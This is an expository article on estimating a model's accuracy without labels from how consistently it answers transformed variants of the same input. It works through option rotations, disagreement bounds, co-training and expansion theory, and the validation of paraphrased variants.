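# Agreement Across Irrelevant Transformations as a Label-Free Estimate of Model Accuracy

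## Estimating accuracy without labels: the problem and the terms

Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating a machine-learning model's accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right, without having the correct answers. The model might be an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, or a language model answering questions. Measuring accuracy normally requires labels, which are correct answers that people have attached to the inputs.

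One family of methods estimates accuracy without labels by comparing the model's answers with one another. Some changes to an input should not change the answer. For example, a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and Paris is the capital of France whether it is listed as option A or option C. Such a change is called an irrelevant transformation, and each transformed copy of the input is a variant. If a model gives different answers to two variants of the same question, we know without a label that at least one answer is wrong. It is harder to tell whether the frequency of these disagreements indicates the model's accuracy, for example whether a model that answers consistently across variants on 90% of questions is more accurate than one that does so on 70%, and by how much.

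### Why an old accuracy figure may not carry over

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a diagnostic system that was trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai and is being considered by hospitals in Guangzhou. The Guangzhou hospitals have plenty of images from their own patients but no labels for them. The problem is more acute with language models. People often put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training a model, and they do this most where labels are expensive, which makes the results expensive to check too. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, tried to predict accuracy in this setting from the model's confidence scores. Their estimator did as well as labelling 40 test examples per task, but no method they compared was reliable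 in every setting. Matching 40 labels is a modest standard, because at a true accuracy of 80%, an estimate from 40 labelled examples has a standard error of about six percentage points.

The accuracy measured in Beijing and Shanghai can serve as the estimate for new data if the new data come from the same source. If they do not, there is a distribution shift, meaning that the joint probability of inputs X and correct answers Y differs between training and test, or P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). Test data from the training source are in-distribution, and test data from a different source are out-of-distribution.

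A distribution shift can change a model's accuracy even when the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of blurry ones. On a test set with nine clear scans for every blurry one, it scores 92%. At a hospital where half the scans are blurry, it scores 80%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a standard correction, importance weighting, which counts each old labelled example more heavily if inputs like it are more common in the new data. Here it would give the blurry scans half the total weight and recover the 80%. This correction assumes that P(Y | X) has stayed the same, so that a given scan still goes with the same diagnosis. If the new hospital diagnoses by a different criterion, the reweighted figure is wrong. Self-agreement can't detect a changed criterion either, because the change affects the correct answers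 but not the model's outputs.

Self-agreement measures the model's behaviour directly on the new data, without reweighting old labels. However, it is fully open to an objection raised in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026). The paper argues that estimators relying only on the evaluated model's outputs inherit its biases, and that distribution shift then amplifies them. Its proposed method adds a second, general-purpose model as a reference.

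### One question in four orders

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The task is to pick which of these will form new soil the fastest: a log rotting in a forest, water running in a stream, a rock sitting in a garden, or waves breaking on a beach. The correct answer is the log.

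Moving every option down one place, and the last to the top, changes the options' letters but not the question. Repeating this gives four orders in all, including the original, called the cyclic rotations. Across the four, each option appears under each letter exactly once. The table shows the four orders with an imaginary model's answers.

| Order | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Option chosen |
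|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | log | stream | rock | waves | A | log |
| Rotation 1 | waves | log | stream | rock | B | log |
| Rotation 2 | rock | waves | log | stream | C | log |
| Rotation 3 | stream | rock | waves | log | A | stream |

The letters A, B, C, A look erratic, but three of the four answers are the same option. A model that answered A every time would look steady but would have picked four different options. So a study has to convert each letter to the text of its option before comparing answers. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count changes this way, as do most careful studies of option order.

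Self-agreement is how consistently one model gives the same answer to an input and its variants, once the answers are in that common form. The simplest of several ways to measure it is to take the fraction of variants whose answers match the original answer. On the soil question, rotations 1 and 2 match and rotation 3 does not, so self-agreement is 2/3.

Modal share is the fraction of variants that receive the most frequent answer. For the log, three of the four orders, including the original, receive the same answer, so the modal share is 3/4. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) compute the same quantity, which they call smoothness, for images and text in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, using ten randomly altered copies of each input.

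A question flips if the model's answer differs for at least one variant, and the flip rate is the share of questions in a set that flip. The soil question flips, so if it is in a quiz of ten and the model also changes its answer on two others, the flip rate is 3/10. A question with one differing answer out of four counts the same as a question with four different answers.

The flip rate also depends on how many variants one tries, because an extra variant can expose a flip but never remove one. *Maya a1* (2026) measured this effect in a model that picks from listed options instead of writing text word by word. Among five-option questions that flip under some ordering, two random orderings exposed 56% of them and four exposed 92%. A flip rate from two orderings is therefore not comparable with one from four. Four options allow 24 orders, and few people want to run them all, so the cyclic rotations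 are a compromise.

None of these scores requires knowing that the log is correct. If the model had chosen the stream all four times, self-agreement and modal share would both be 1 and the question would not flip.

### One answer, one test set, several models

People want three things from such scores, and a score that provides one may be useless for another. A doctor reading one scan wants to know whether the model's answer for that scan is right. A hospital deciding whether to install the model wants to know its overall accuracy on the hospital's patients. A buyer choosing among five models may only need to know which is best.

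*Maya a1* reports that the base model was right on 41.6% of the questions where its answer flipped and 78.6% of those where it did not. A flip is therefore a useful warning that a single answer may be wrong, but it does not cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones.

Figures from Hanna and Feng's *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) show the other two uses most clearly. They tested four language models on every rotation of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the table below, the stable share is 100 minus their flip rate, and the last column shows the error from using the stable share as the accuracy estimate.

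| Model | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | Stable share (%) | Stable share minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.47 | 22.54 | 77.46 | −7.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.84 | 20.26 | 79.74 | −2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.30 | 31.23 | 68.77 | −5.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.12 | 54.74 | 45.26 | −13.86 |

The stable share ranks the models mostly correctly. It rightly puts Llama last and Qwen third, but it reverses the top two, where the more accurate model flips more. It is a poor estimate of accuracy, off by 2 points for one model and 14 for another. Estimating the accuracy figure itself requires learning how agreement maps to accuracy, usually from a labelled reference set from another source.

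Studies report such results with a few standard measures. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. R squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted model accounts for. For a straight line fitted to one predictor, it equals the square of Pearson's correlation. In the table, accuracy and stable share have a Pearson's correlation of 0.99, an R squared of 0.97 and a Spearman's correlation of 0.8. All three are high even though the raw stable share missed Llama's accuracy by 14 points, because adding a constant to a quantity or multiplying it by a positive constant does not change its correlation with another.

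Four models are too few to prove much, and the swap at the top could be due to chance. The top two models differ by 2.6 points in accuracy and 2.3 points in flip rate, both under two standard errors if we treat their results as independent. On ARC-Challenge, Hanna and Feng found the same pair in the expected order, with the more accurate model flipping less. In a larger study of 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. That correlation is very strong, but it comes from pooling strong and weak models on easy and hard tests. It is a much less reliable guide for a buyer comparing two good models on one test, where the range is much narrower.

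Agreement can also estimate accuracy correctly for a whole set while failing to identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a model takes a ten-question quiz, gets three questions wrong in the original order, and gives the same three wrong answers in every rotation. It flips on three other questions, which it had answered correctly. The stable share and the accuracy are both 70%, but someone who distrusted the answers that flipped would reject three correct answers and keep all three wrong ones.

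Ng and colleagues evaluate ranking and accuracy estimation separately. They test ranking with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on whether the score puts each pair of models in the right order. They test accuracy estimates with R squared and with the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy. A rank correlation alone does not show that a score can estimate a model's accuracy.

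### Other things that go by the name of consistency

Two other measurements are easily confused with self-agreement. The first compares separately trained models on the same unchanged inputs. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) trained a network twice on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two copies disagreed on unlabelled test points. The disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but they found that it was very close to the test error. Later work on agreement on the line extends the comparison to out-of-distribution data. These results are encouraging for label-free estimation, but they do not necessarily apply to self-agreement. Two separately trained models can make different mistakes, whereas a single model processes every variant of a question with the same weights and the same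 gaps in its knowledge.

The other asks one language model exactly the same question several times. Language models usually pick each next word with some randomness, so the answers can vary. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) formalises the hypothesis behind this method, that correct answers cluster while incorrect ones scatter. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes the familiar weakness that a model repeating one wrong answer looks confident and correct.

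Repeated sampling and changed inputs test different things. For a fixed prompt, the model's next-word probabilities are deterministic, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out, so a model that always takes the most probable word should give the same answer every time. Hanna and Feng ran their models at that setting, and GPT-4.1 mini still changed its answer on a fifth of the MMLU questions when the options were reordered. Rewording can also change answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that answers often depended on the exact phrasing, even on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. When words are sampled randomly, a changed answer may come from the reordering or from the sampling, and an experimenter has to resample the unchanged question to tell which.

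### Origins

The oldest idea behind self-agreement comes from software engineering. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. They proposed running the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the links work in both directions, the distance must be the same, so a different distance exposes a bug. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) covers the use of such relations to test learned models and gives sin(x) = sin(π − x) as the simplest case. Computer vision adopted transformed inputs for a different purpose, to improve predictions. Test-time augmentation runs a trained model on several transformed copies of an input and combines the outputs. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, cite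 an early version by Krizhevsky and colleagues that averaged over five patches of an image and their mirror images. However, *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that standard flips, rotations and colour changes lowered accuracy on three medical image benchmarks. *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020) instead used the transformed copies to score how far to trust a single prediction. The use of disagreement for validation goes back at least to Madani, Pennock and Flake, who in *Co-Validation* trained two classifiers on separate halves of the labelled data and counted how often they differed on unlabelled data. They noted that this count gives only a lower bound on the error, because the two classifiers can agree on a wrong answer.

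## What disagreement proves and what agreement does not

The lower bound that Madani and colleagues noted for two classifiers also holds for one model and its variants, and it needs no assumption about how the model makes mistakes. Let e₁ be the model's error rate on a set of inputs, e₂ its error rate on one variant of each, and d the share of inputs on which the two answers differ. Every disagreement contains at least one error, so counting over the whole set gives

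e₁ + e₂ ≥ d.

If mirroring the images changes a classifier's answer on 20% of them, its error rate averaged over the originals and the mirror images is at least 10%.

The bound doesn't show whether the errors are on the originals or the mirror images. The classifier might be right on every original and wrong on a fifth of the mirror images. For someone who will only use the originals, the bound alone doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

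This bound also depends on the transformation being irrelevant. Suppose a question's last option is "both A and B". After a rotation, those letters point to different options, so the model might change its answer and be right both times. If this happens on 2% of questions, the guaranteed minimum for the sum of the two error rates falls from the disagreement rate d to d minus two percentage points.

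With more than two variants, the modal share gives an upper bound on accuracy. On any one question, the correct answer can't appear more often than the most frequent answer, so the fraction of variants the model gets right is at most the modal share. Accuracy averaged over all variants is therefore at most the mean modal share.

If a model answers 1,000 questions in four rotations each and flips on 200 of them, at least 200 of its 4,000 answers are wrong, because each flipped question has at least one wrong answer. Its average error is therefore at least 5%. The modal shares can raise this bound, even with the flip rate fixed at 20%. If the answers to all 200 questions split three to one, the mean modal share is 0.95 and the bound stays at 5%. If they all split two to two, the mean is 0.90 and the error is at least 10%. If the model chose four different options on each of the 200 questions,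 the error is at least 15%.

Flip rates give a valid but loose lower bound on a model's average error. For Hanna and Feng's four models, dividing the MMLU flip rates by four gives lower bounds between 5% and 14%. They measured error rates between 16% and 41%, so the flips accounted for roughly a third of each model's errors.

The same reasoning works for any rule that correct answers must obey. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used rules such as two categories being mutually exclusive. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it a person, at least one is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, built alarms this way for language models that grade other models' answers. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key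 would let every grader reach it. In the example with 200 three-to-one splits, an alarm set at 97% average accuracy would go off and one set at 95% would not. If the alarm stays silent, some answer key, perhaps a far-fetched one, would let the graders reach the minimum, but they may still fall short of it on the correct key.

### Why agreement guarantees no accuracy

Agreement gives no matching bound on accuracy. If two experts disagree on a test, they can't both have perfect scores, but Corrada-Emmanuel points out that if they agree on every answer, their shared score could be anything. The same answers can score differently under different answer keys. If a model picks the same option in all four rotations of every question, one possible key makes all of its answers right and another makes all of them wrong. Its self-agreement is 1 under both keys because computing it doesn't require the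 key.

Disagreement can guarantee some accuracy. A model that answers "true" to one variant of a true-or-false question and "false" to the other is right exactly once. If it does this on every question, its average accuracy is exactly 50%. If it always gives both variants the same answer, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The standard counterexample is an image classifier that outputs "cat" for every image. Flips, crops and colour changes never change its output, so its self-agreement is perfect. Its accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, 100% on a folder of cat photographs, and 0% on a folder of dog photographs.

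A language model can answer consistently without using the content of the question. Rotating the answer options exposes a model that always answers A, but not one that always picks the longest option. The second model picks the same text in every ordering, so its flip rate is zero, and its accuracy depends entirely on how often the correct option is the longest. If the test's writers wrote careful, heavily qualified correct answers and short wrong ones, it might still do quite well.

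Agreement matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which of two models is better. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) uses the fact that items on which two classifiers agree cancel out of an accuracy comparison, since both are right or both are wrong. The buyer can therefore find the exact gap in accuracy by labelling only the disagreements. These labels don't determine either model's accuracy, so a five-point gap could be between 90% and 85% or between 30% and 25%. The method can also fail for F1, the paper's subject, which balances the share of positive cases a classifier finds against the share of its positive calls that are correct. The unlabelled agreements can change which classifier has the higher F1.

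### An exact figure from independent errors

Turning agreement into an accuracy figure requires an assumption about the errors. The simplest set of assumptions is that the model has the same accuracy p on every variant, that its errors on two variants of a question are independent, and that its wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. With K options, two answers can then agree in two ways. Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case they match one time in K − 1. So

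agreement = p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1).

Solving for p and keeping the solution that is better than chance gives

p = [1 + √((K − 1)(K × agreement − 1))]/K.

For four options and an agreement of 0.8, the square root is √(3 × 2.2), or about 2.57, and p is about 0.89. The equation can have two solutions, so the condition "better than chance" is needed to choose between them. On true-or-false questions, for example, a model with an agreement of 0.8 could be right about 89% or 11% of the time.

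The estimate of 0.89 is suspiciously close to the highest accuracy possible. If two variants disagree on 20% of questions, their average accuracy can't exceed 90%, only about one point above the estimate. The estimate is this high because it assumes the variants' errors are independent, and independent errors rarely fall on the same question. Under that assumption, both answers are wrong on only about 1% of questions, so nearly every error shows up as a disagreement. If the errors coincide more often than that, the true accuracy is lower than the estimate.

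When one model answers variants of the same input, its errors coincide much more often than independent errors would. If a language model learned the wrong year for a battle from its training text, it will tend to pick that year wherever it appears among the answer choices. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the background, it will probably make the same mistake on the mirrored photograph, which still has the snow. An irrelevant transformation preserves everything that bears on the answer, which usually includes whatever misled the model.

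Under the formula, a model with independent errors and 89% accuracy should give the same wrong answer in all four rotations on about five questions in a million. But Zhang (2026) found in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* that 60% of all wrong answers to a set of financial questions came where the model's consistency was 0.8 or higher.

Even separately trained networks share many of their errors. If their errors were independent and rare, two networks would disagree almost twice as often as either one errs. Jiang and Baek found that the disagreement rate was about equal to the error rate, which is only possible if at least half of one network's errors fall on inputs that the other also gets wrong. Their result also depends on how well the networks' confidence matches their accuracy.

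We can put repeated errors into the formula directly. Suppose that on a share c of the questions the model gives the same wrong answer to every variant, while on the rest it has accuracy q and independent errors as before. With four options,

agreement = c + (1 − c)[q² + (1 − q)²/3],

and overall accuracy is (1 − c)q. The table holds agreement at 0.8 and varies c.

| Questions with a repeated wrong answer (%) | Accuracy on the other questions (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
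|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| 5 | 88.6 | 84.2 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 79.1 |
| 20 | 86.2 | 69.0 |
| 40 | 80.9 | 48.5 |

Accuracy falls by about one point for each additional point of repeated errors, and we can't use the agreement rate to choose a row. More rotations would separate stable answers from unstable ones, but not correct stable answers from wrong ones.

### Independence between views of the input

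The inputs are a more promising source of independence. In co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, each input has two parts, called views, and a separate classifier uses each one. To find the topic of a web page, one classifier might use the words on the page and the other the links that point to it. The method assumes that the views are independent given the correct label. Among pages about football, for instance, the wording would give no further clue about the links.

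Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that agreement does limit error under this assumption. The label is the only thing connecting the two views, so two classifiers that often agree must both be detecting it. Suppose that when the second classifier answers "football", the first gives a different answer a fraction d of the time. If this fraction is below one half for every label, then, ignoring sampling error, the first classifier's error rate on football pages is at most d/(1 − 2d). For example, if d is 10%, the error rate is at most 12.5%.

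The theorem excludes the constant predictor, because the classifiers must predict each label often enough for its disagreement rate to be measurable, but it allows a pair of classifiers that both call football pages "politics" and politics pages "football". They agree as often as a correct pair would, so the bound holds only up to a renaming of the labels. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using a small amount of labelled data to find the right names.

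It is hard to check without labels whether the views are independent given the label, because the condition must hold within each true class. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that it is at best approximately true in practice. It is false for a photograph and its mirror image, because either one can be reconstructed exactly from the other, even when we know that both show a dog.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, an earlier paper with the same title as the one on logical rules, worked with agreement rates among several classifiers on yes-or-no questions. For two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂, and with e₁₂ as the share of inputs that both get wrong,

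agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

This is an exact identity, and it shows what is missing from the disagreement bound. Agreement consists of shared successes plus shared errors, and the unknown e₁₂ is the whole difficulty. If errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁e₂ and the identity becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, but adding a third gives three equations with three unknowns, which we can solve. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64, so the first classifier's error rate is 10%. The other two error rates are 20% and 30%. We must again assume that each classifier does better than chance, because replacing every error rate e with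 1 − e leaves all the agreement rates unchanged.

They tried this on NELL, a system that learns facts from web text and sorts noun phrases into categories such as rivers, birds and cities. Its classifiers use different evidence about a phrase, such as its spelling or the adjectives and verbs that occur with it. When they assumed that three of the classifiers were independent, their estimates of the error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is a large error, because many of the true rates were only a few per cent. Some of the estimates also fell outside the range from 0 to 50% where the true rates had to lie.

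Impossible estimates like these show, without labels, that the assumptions are wrong, though plausible estimates don't show that they are right. The researchers used labels to measure the dependence between classifiers' errors. They divided the rate at which two classifiers erred together by the rate that independence predicts, and the ratio differed from 1 by 8.2 on average. Pairs of classifiers were making the same mistakes roughly nine times as often as independence predicts, even though NELL's developers had tried to make their errors independent.

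Without the assumption that classifiers err independently, there are too few equations to solve for their error rates. Four classifiers give 11 agreement rates, for pairs, triples and the full set, but have 15 unknown individual and joint error rates. The researchers chose the solution in which the errors were as close to independent as the observed agreement allowed. On NELL, with four classifiers and about 20,000 examples per category, this reduced the average gap between estimated and true error rates to 0.49 percentage points. On a harder task, using brain scans to identify which of two passages of a novel a person was reading, the gap was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

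Three or more rotations of a question are a poor substitute for the classifiers, because a model can make the same mistake on every rotation. If a model never changes its answer, every agreement rate is 1, and the solution with the least dependence sets every error rate to 0. A model that always picks the longest option would therefore receive a perfect score. NELL's classifiers used different evidence, so they had some chance of making different mistakes.

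Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, took the views approach nearly to its limit. They note that error cannot be estimated without labels unless something is assumed, because the unlabelled inputs contain no information about which label goes with which input. They assume that each input divides into three views that are independent given the label, and that the model's loss, a numerical penalty for its predictions, is a sum of contributions from the three views. Nothing else has to carry over from training, so the test data may look completely different and the model may fit them badly.

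Their method averages products of the model's scores across the views. Under the independence assumption, each average is a sum over the hidden classes. Three views give enough of these sums to recover how common each class is and how the model scores its members, but two do not. The method also fails if the views carry no information about the label, and it can't detect a change in the names of the classes. If everyone agreed to write 0 for one and 1 for zero, a classifier that tells those two digits apart would go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, with no change in the images.

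To test the method, Steinhardt and Liang had to construct data that satisfied the assumption. They drew three images of the same handwritten digit at random from MNIST and interleaved their pixels, so that every third pixel came from the same source image. They then changed the brightness of each pixel in the test images according to its distance from the centre, and their estimates stayed close to the true loss as the distortion grew. This confirms that the mathematics works if the assumption holds, but it is not evidence that ordinary images come in three independent views. The assumption can be relaxed somewhat, for example by requiring independence only within each style of writing a 4 instead of among all 4s, but the paper leaves open whether the error can still be estimated if the views are partly dependent.

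### Expansion: limiting repeated errors without independence

Variants of an input are strongly dependent, so a theory of self-agreement cannot assume independence. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) offer such a theory in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They wanted to explain why training a network to give consistent answers on altered images makes it more accurate, and in doing so proved that under certain conditions a low flip rate implies a low error rate.

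Their idea is to link different inputs through the variants they share. Two photographs are neighbours if transforming each one, perhaps with a tiny further change to the pixels, can produce the same image. Expansion means that, for some constant c above 1, adding all the neighbours within a class to any set that makes up at most half of that class either makes the set at least c times as probable or covers the whole class. Any sizeable group of dog photographs therefore has neighbours among the remaining dog photographs.

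Now suppose a classifier calls some of the dogs, and every variant of them, "cat". If these are fewer than half of the dogs, expansion guarantees that they have neighbours among the other dogs. A neighbour that the classifier correctly calls "dog" shares a variant with one of the misclassified dogs. The classifier calls that variant "cat", because the misclassified dog never flips, so the correctly classified neighbour does flip. A large group of repeated errors therefore has a border of inputs with inconsistent answers, and a low flip rate means that the border, and hence the group, must be small.

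The exact result uses a strict flip rate R, the share of inputs for which at least one allowed transformation changes the answer. If every class receives a share of the predictions greater than R × max(2/(c − 1), 2), the model's error is at most R × max(c/(c − 1), 2), again up to a renaming of the classes. With c = 1.5 and R = 2%, the error is at most 6% if every class receives more than 8% of the predictions. With c = 1.1 and the same R, the limit rises to 22%, and every class must receive more than 40% of the predictions, which is impossible with three or more classes.

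The condition on class frequencies rules out a classifier that always answers "cat", and anyone can check it without labels. It is hard to meet when there are many classes. With K classes, the rarest predicted class has at most a 1/K share of the predictions, so R must be below 1/(2K) even if c is large. That limit is 5% for ten classes and 0.05% for a thousand. Real classifiers with a thousand classes change their predictions far more often than that under ordinary transformations, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

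The other quantities are harder to check. Testing a handful of variants can only underestimate R, as with any flip rate. Expansion is a property of the whole population of possible images, and a finite sample won't show it because any two photographs in a collection are usually too far apart to share a variant. Wei and colleagues got around this by searching all the images that BigGAN, an image-generating network, could produce. They found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified images, whereas the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. This makes expansion plausible for generated images, but it doesn't provide a value of c for a hospital's scans.

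*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a procedure for checking a related expansion condition from finite data, and reports evidence that the condition holds on real datasets. The condition requires points with wrong or missing provisional labels to have many neighbours with correct ones. Checking it seems to require knowing which provisional labels are wrong for at least part of the data, and label-free estimation doesn't have that information.

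The idea looks much weaker for question answering. A series of small changes can turn a picture of one dog into a picture of another, with every picture in between still showing a dog, but no series of rewordings can turn a question about soil into one about the capital of France without changing what it asks. Because the rewordings of one question never connect to a different question, a model can give the same wrong answer to all of them without ever contradicting itself. A language model's factual errors are often of this kind.

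Stronger transformations would connect more inputs and raise c, which is how Wei and colleagues explain why aggressive image alterations work in training. But a transformation strong enough to connect most dog images may also connect some of them to wolf images. A perfect classifier would then change its label when those images were transformed, so disagreement would no longer prove an error.

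## Choosing the transformations and scoring the agreement

Disagreement proves an error only if the correct answer to the original determines the correct answer to the variant. Software testers call a rule linking the two answers a metamorphic relation. Whether a transformation is irrelevant depends on the task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should not affect a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The same change does matter to a program that predicts star ratings, because an excellent film deserves more stars than a good one.

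Some transformations preserve the correct answer and others change it. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but if an X-ray shows a lesion in the left lung, a program that reports the side should give the opposite answer for the mirror image. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) drew 191 relations of both kinds for language tasks from a review of 1,024 papers. Paraphrasing a text should not change the output, while swapping the two people in a relationship such as parent and child should reverse the predicted relationship.

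If a transformation changes which answer is correct, the experimenter has to reverse that change before comparing the model's answers. This is easy for reordered options and harder for negation, one of ten kinds of change that Zhang applied to financial questions. On a true-or-false question, the experimenter can flip the second answer back. But if a question asks which of four assets is a bond and its negation asks which is not, the negation has three correct answers, and the experimenter can't predict which one the model should pick. A score that compared the raw answers would also give a model credit for overlooking the word "not".

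### Flips, crops, rotations and greyscale

The usual transformations for images are mirroring, cropping, rotating and removing colour. They suit photographs of animals and household objects, but each fails on some tasks. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that answers 6 and then 9 is right both times. Mirroring turns a "b" into a "d". Cropping a photograph of a dog may remove the dog, and a greyscale photograph may not show whether a tomato is ripe.

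A useful variant has to preserve both the correct answer and the evidence for it. Rotating the 6 changes the correct answer, so a disagreement doesn't show that the classifier made an error. Turning the tomato grey removes the colour evidence but leaves the tomato just as ripe, so a classifier that changes its answer has made an error on one of the two copies. That error still counts towards the lower bound on the two error rates, but it reveals little about how the classifier does on colour photographs.

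An experimenter can usually check an image transformation once for a whole task, by considering how it affects each class and showing people a sample of the results. For digits, keeping the rotations small may be enough. Medical images need a separate check, given the losses that *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* reported.

### Reordered and relabelled options

Reordering the options involves no rewriting, so it rarely changes a question's meaning. The main exceptions are questions with options that refer to other options. For example, "All of the above" makes no sense as the first option. The experimenter can find most of these questions by searching for a few such phrases, and leave them out.

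A model that always picks option A gives consistent answers when the options are paraphrased, because A keeps its meaning, but inconsistent answers when they are reordered. A model that always picks the longest option gives consistent answers under any reordering, but its answer changes if a paraphrase makes a different option the longest. Testing for both biases requires both transformations.

Changing the option labels can have a much larger effect than changing the order of the options. In *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested shuffling the options and, separately, replacing their letters with emoji. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, Baichuan2 13B scored 59.1% on the original questions, 57.7% after shuffling and 41.8% with emoji. On MMLU, the corresponding scores for Llama 2 70B were 69.1%, 67.9% and 67.0%.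 The emoji don't change the meaning of any question, but Baichuan2 apparently had trouble with the unfamiliar format, so its disagreements on the emoji versions would mostly measure that trouble.

Zhou and colleagues also converted each question to a true-or-false format by showing the model the correct option and asking whether it was correct, so the right answer was always yes. Baichuan2 7B's accuracy on C-Eval rose from 54.3% to 88.5%, while Vicuna 13B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 55.7% to 28.3%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. These figures probably depend more on how readily each model says yes than on what it knows. Building these variants also requires the answer key, so a label-free version would have to ask about every option.

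### Paraphrases that change the difficulty

A paraphrase can keep a question's meaning and still make it easier or harder. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the wording of the answer options matters. In its tests, a model's answer is the option whose text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question; the model doesn't write the option's letter. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write five alternative wordings of each option and scored each option by its most probable wording, a method they call ParaEval.

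On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, ParaEval turned 149 of a small English model's right answers into wrong ones and 102 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy fell by only about two points, although roughly a tenth of the results changed. For a matching Spanish model, 124 answers became wrong and 126 became right, so accuracy rose by 0.1 points even though 250 results changed. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. These counts also leave out switches from one wrong option to another.

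Some of the changes look like fair tests. When "They slow down" and "They speed up" became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the model switched to the wrong answer by a tiny margin, so it had probably never strongly favored the right one. Others are more doubtful. In a question about identifying minerals, one paraphrase shortened the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", to "Streak test". The model then got the question right, but the technical name is a strong hint to anyone who has seen it in a textbook.

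The paraphraser also has to treat all the options alike. When the researchers reworded only the correct option, the English model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 79.9% on ARC-Easy and from 33.3% to 62.5% on MMLU. It rose only because the correct option had several chances to appear in a wording to which the model assigned a high probability, while each wrong option had one. ParaEval therefore rewords every option, but a small asymmetry remains. The paraphraser first answers the question in its own words, and the researchers keep that answer as an extra wording only if it is correct. An experimenter without labels would have to drop this step.

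Added text carries a similar risk. Zhang inserted irrelevant but plausible sentences into some questions and true background facts into others. A sentence is harmless if it has no bearing on the answer, but a background fact may give the answer away.

### Validating generated variants

Reading every paraphrase of thousands of questions is impractical, so researchers combine automatic filters with small human samples. Janeiro and colleagues removed duplicates and any paraphrase that matched the wording of a different option. Two annotators then read 20 English paraphrases and accepted 19. The rejected paraphrase was for a question asking which two terms describe weather. It changed "wind direction and amount of erosion" from a pair of terms into a clause about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. The result is encouraging, but with only 20 paraphrases checked, the true failure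 rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 25%.

Zhang used one language model to write the variants and another to check them, and the checker passed 98.8%. The variants may have been good, or the checker may have been lenient. With a checker from a different company, the share of answers that were both consistent and wrong changed by less than one percentage point. This is mildly reassuring, though two lenient checkers would also give similar results.

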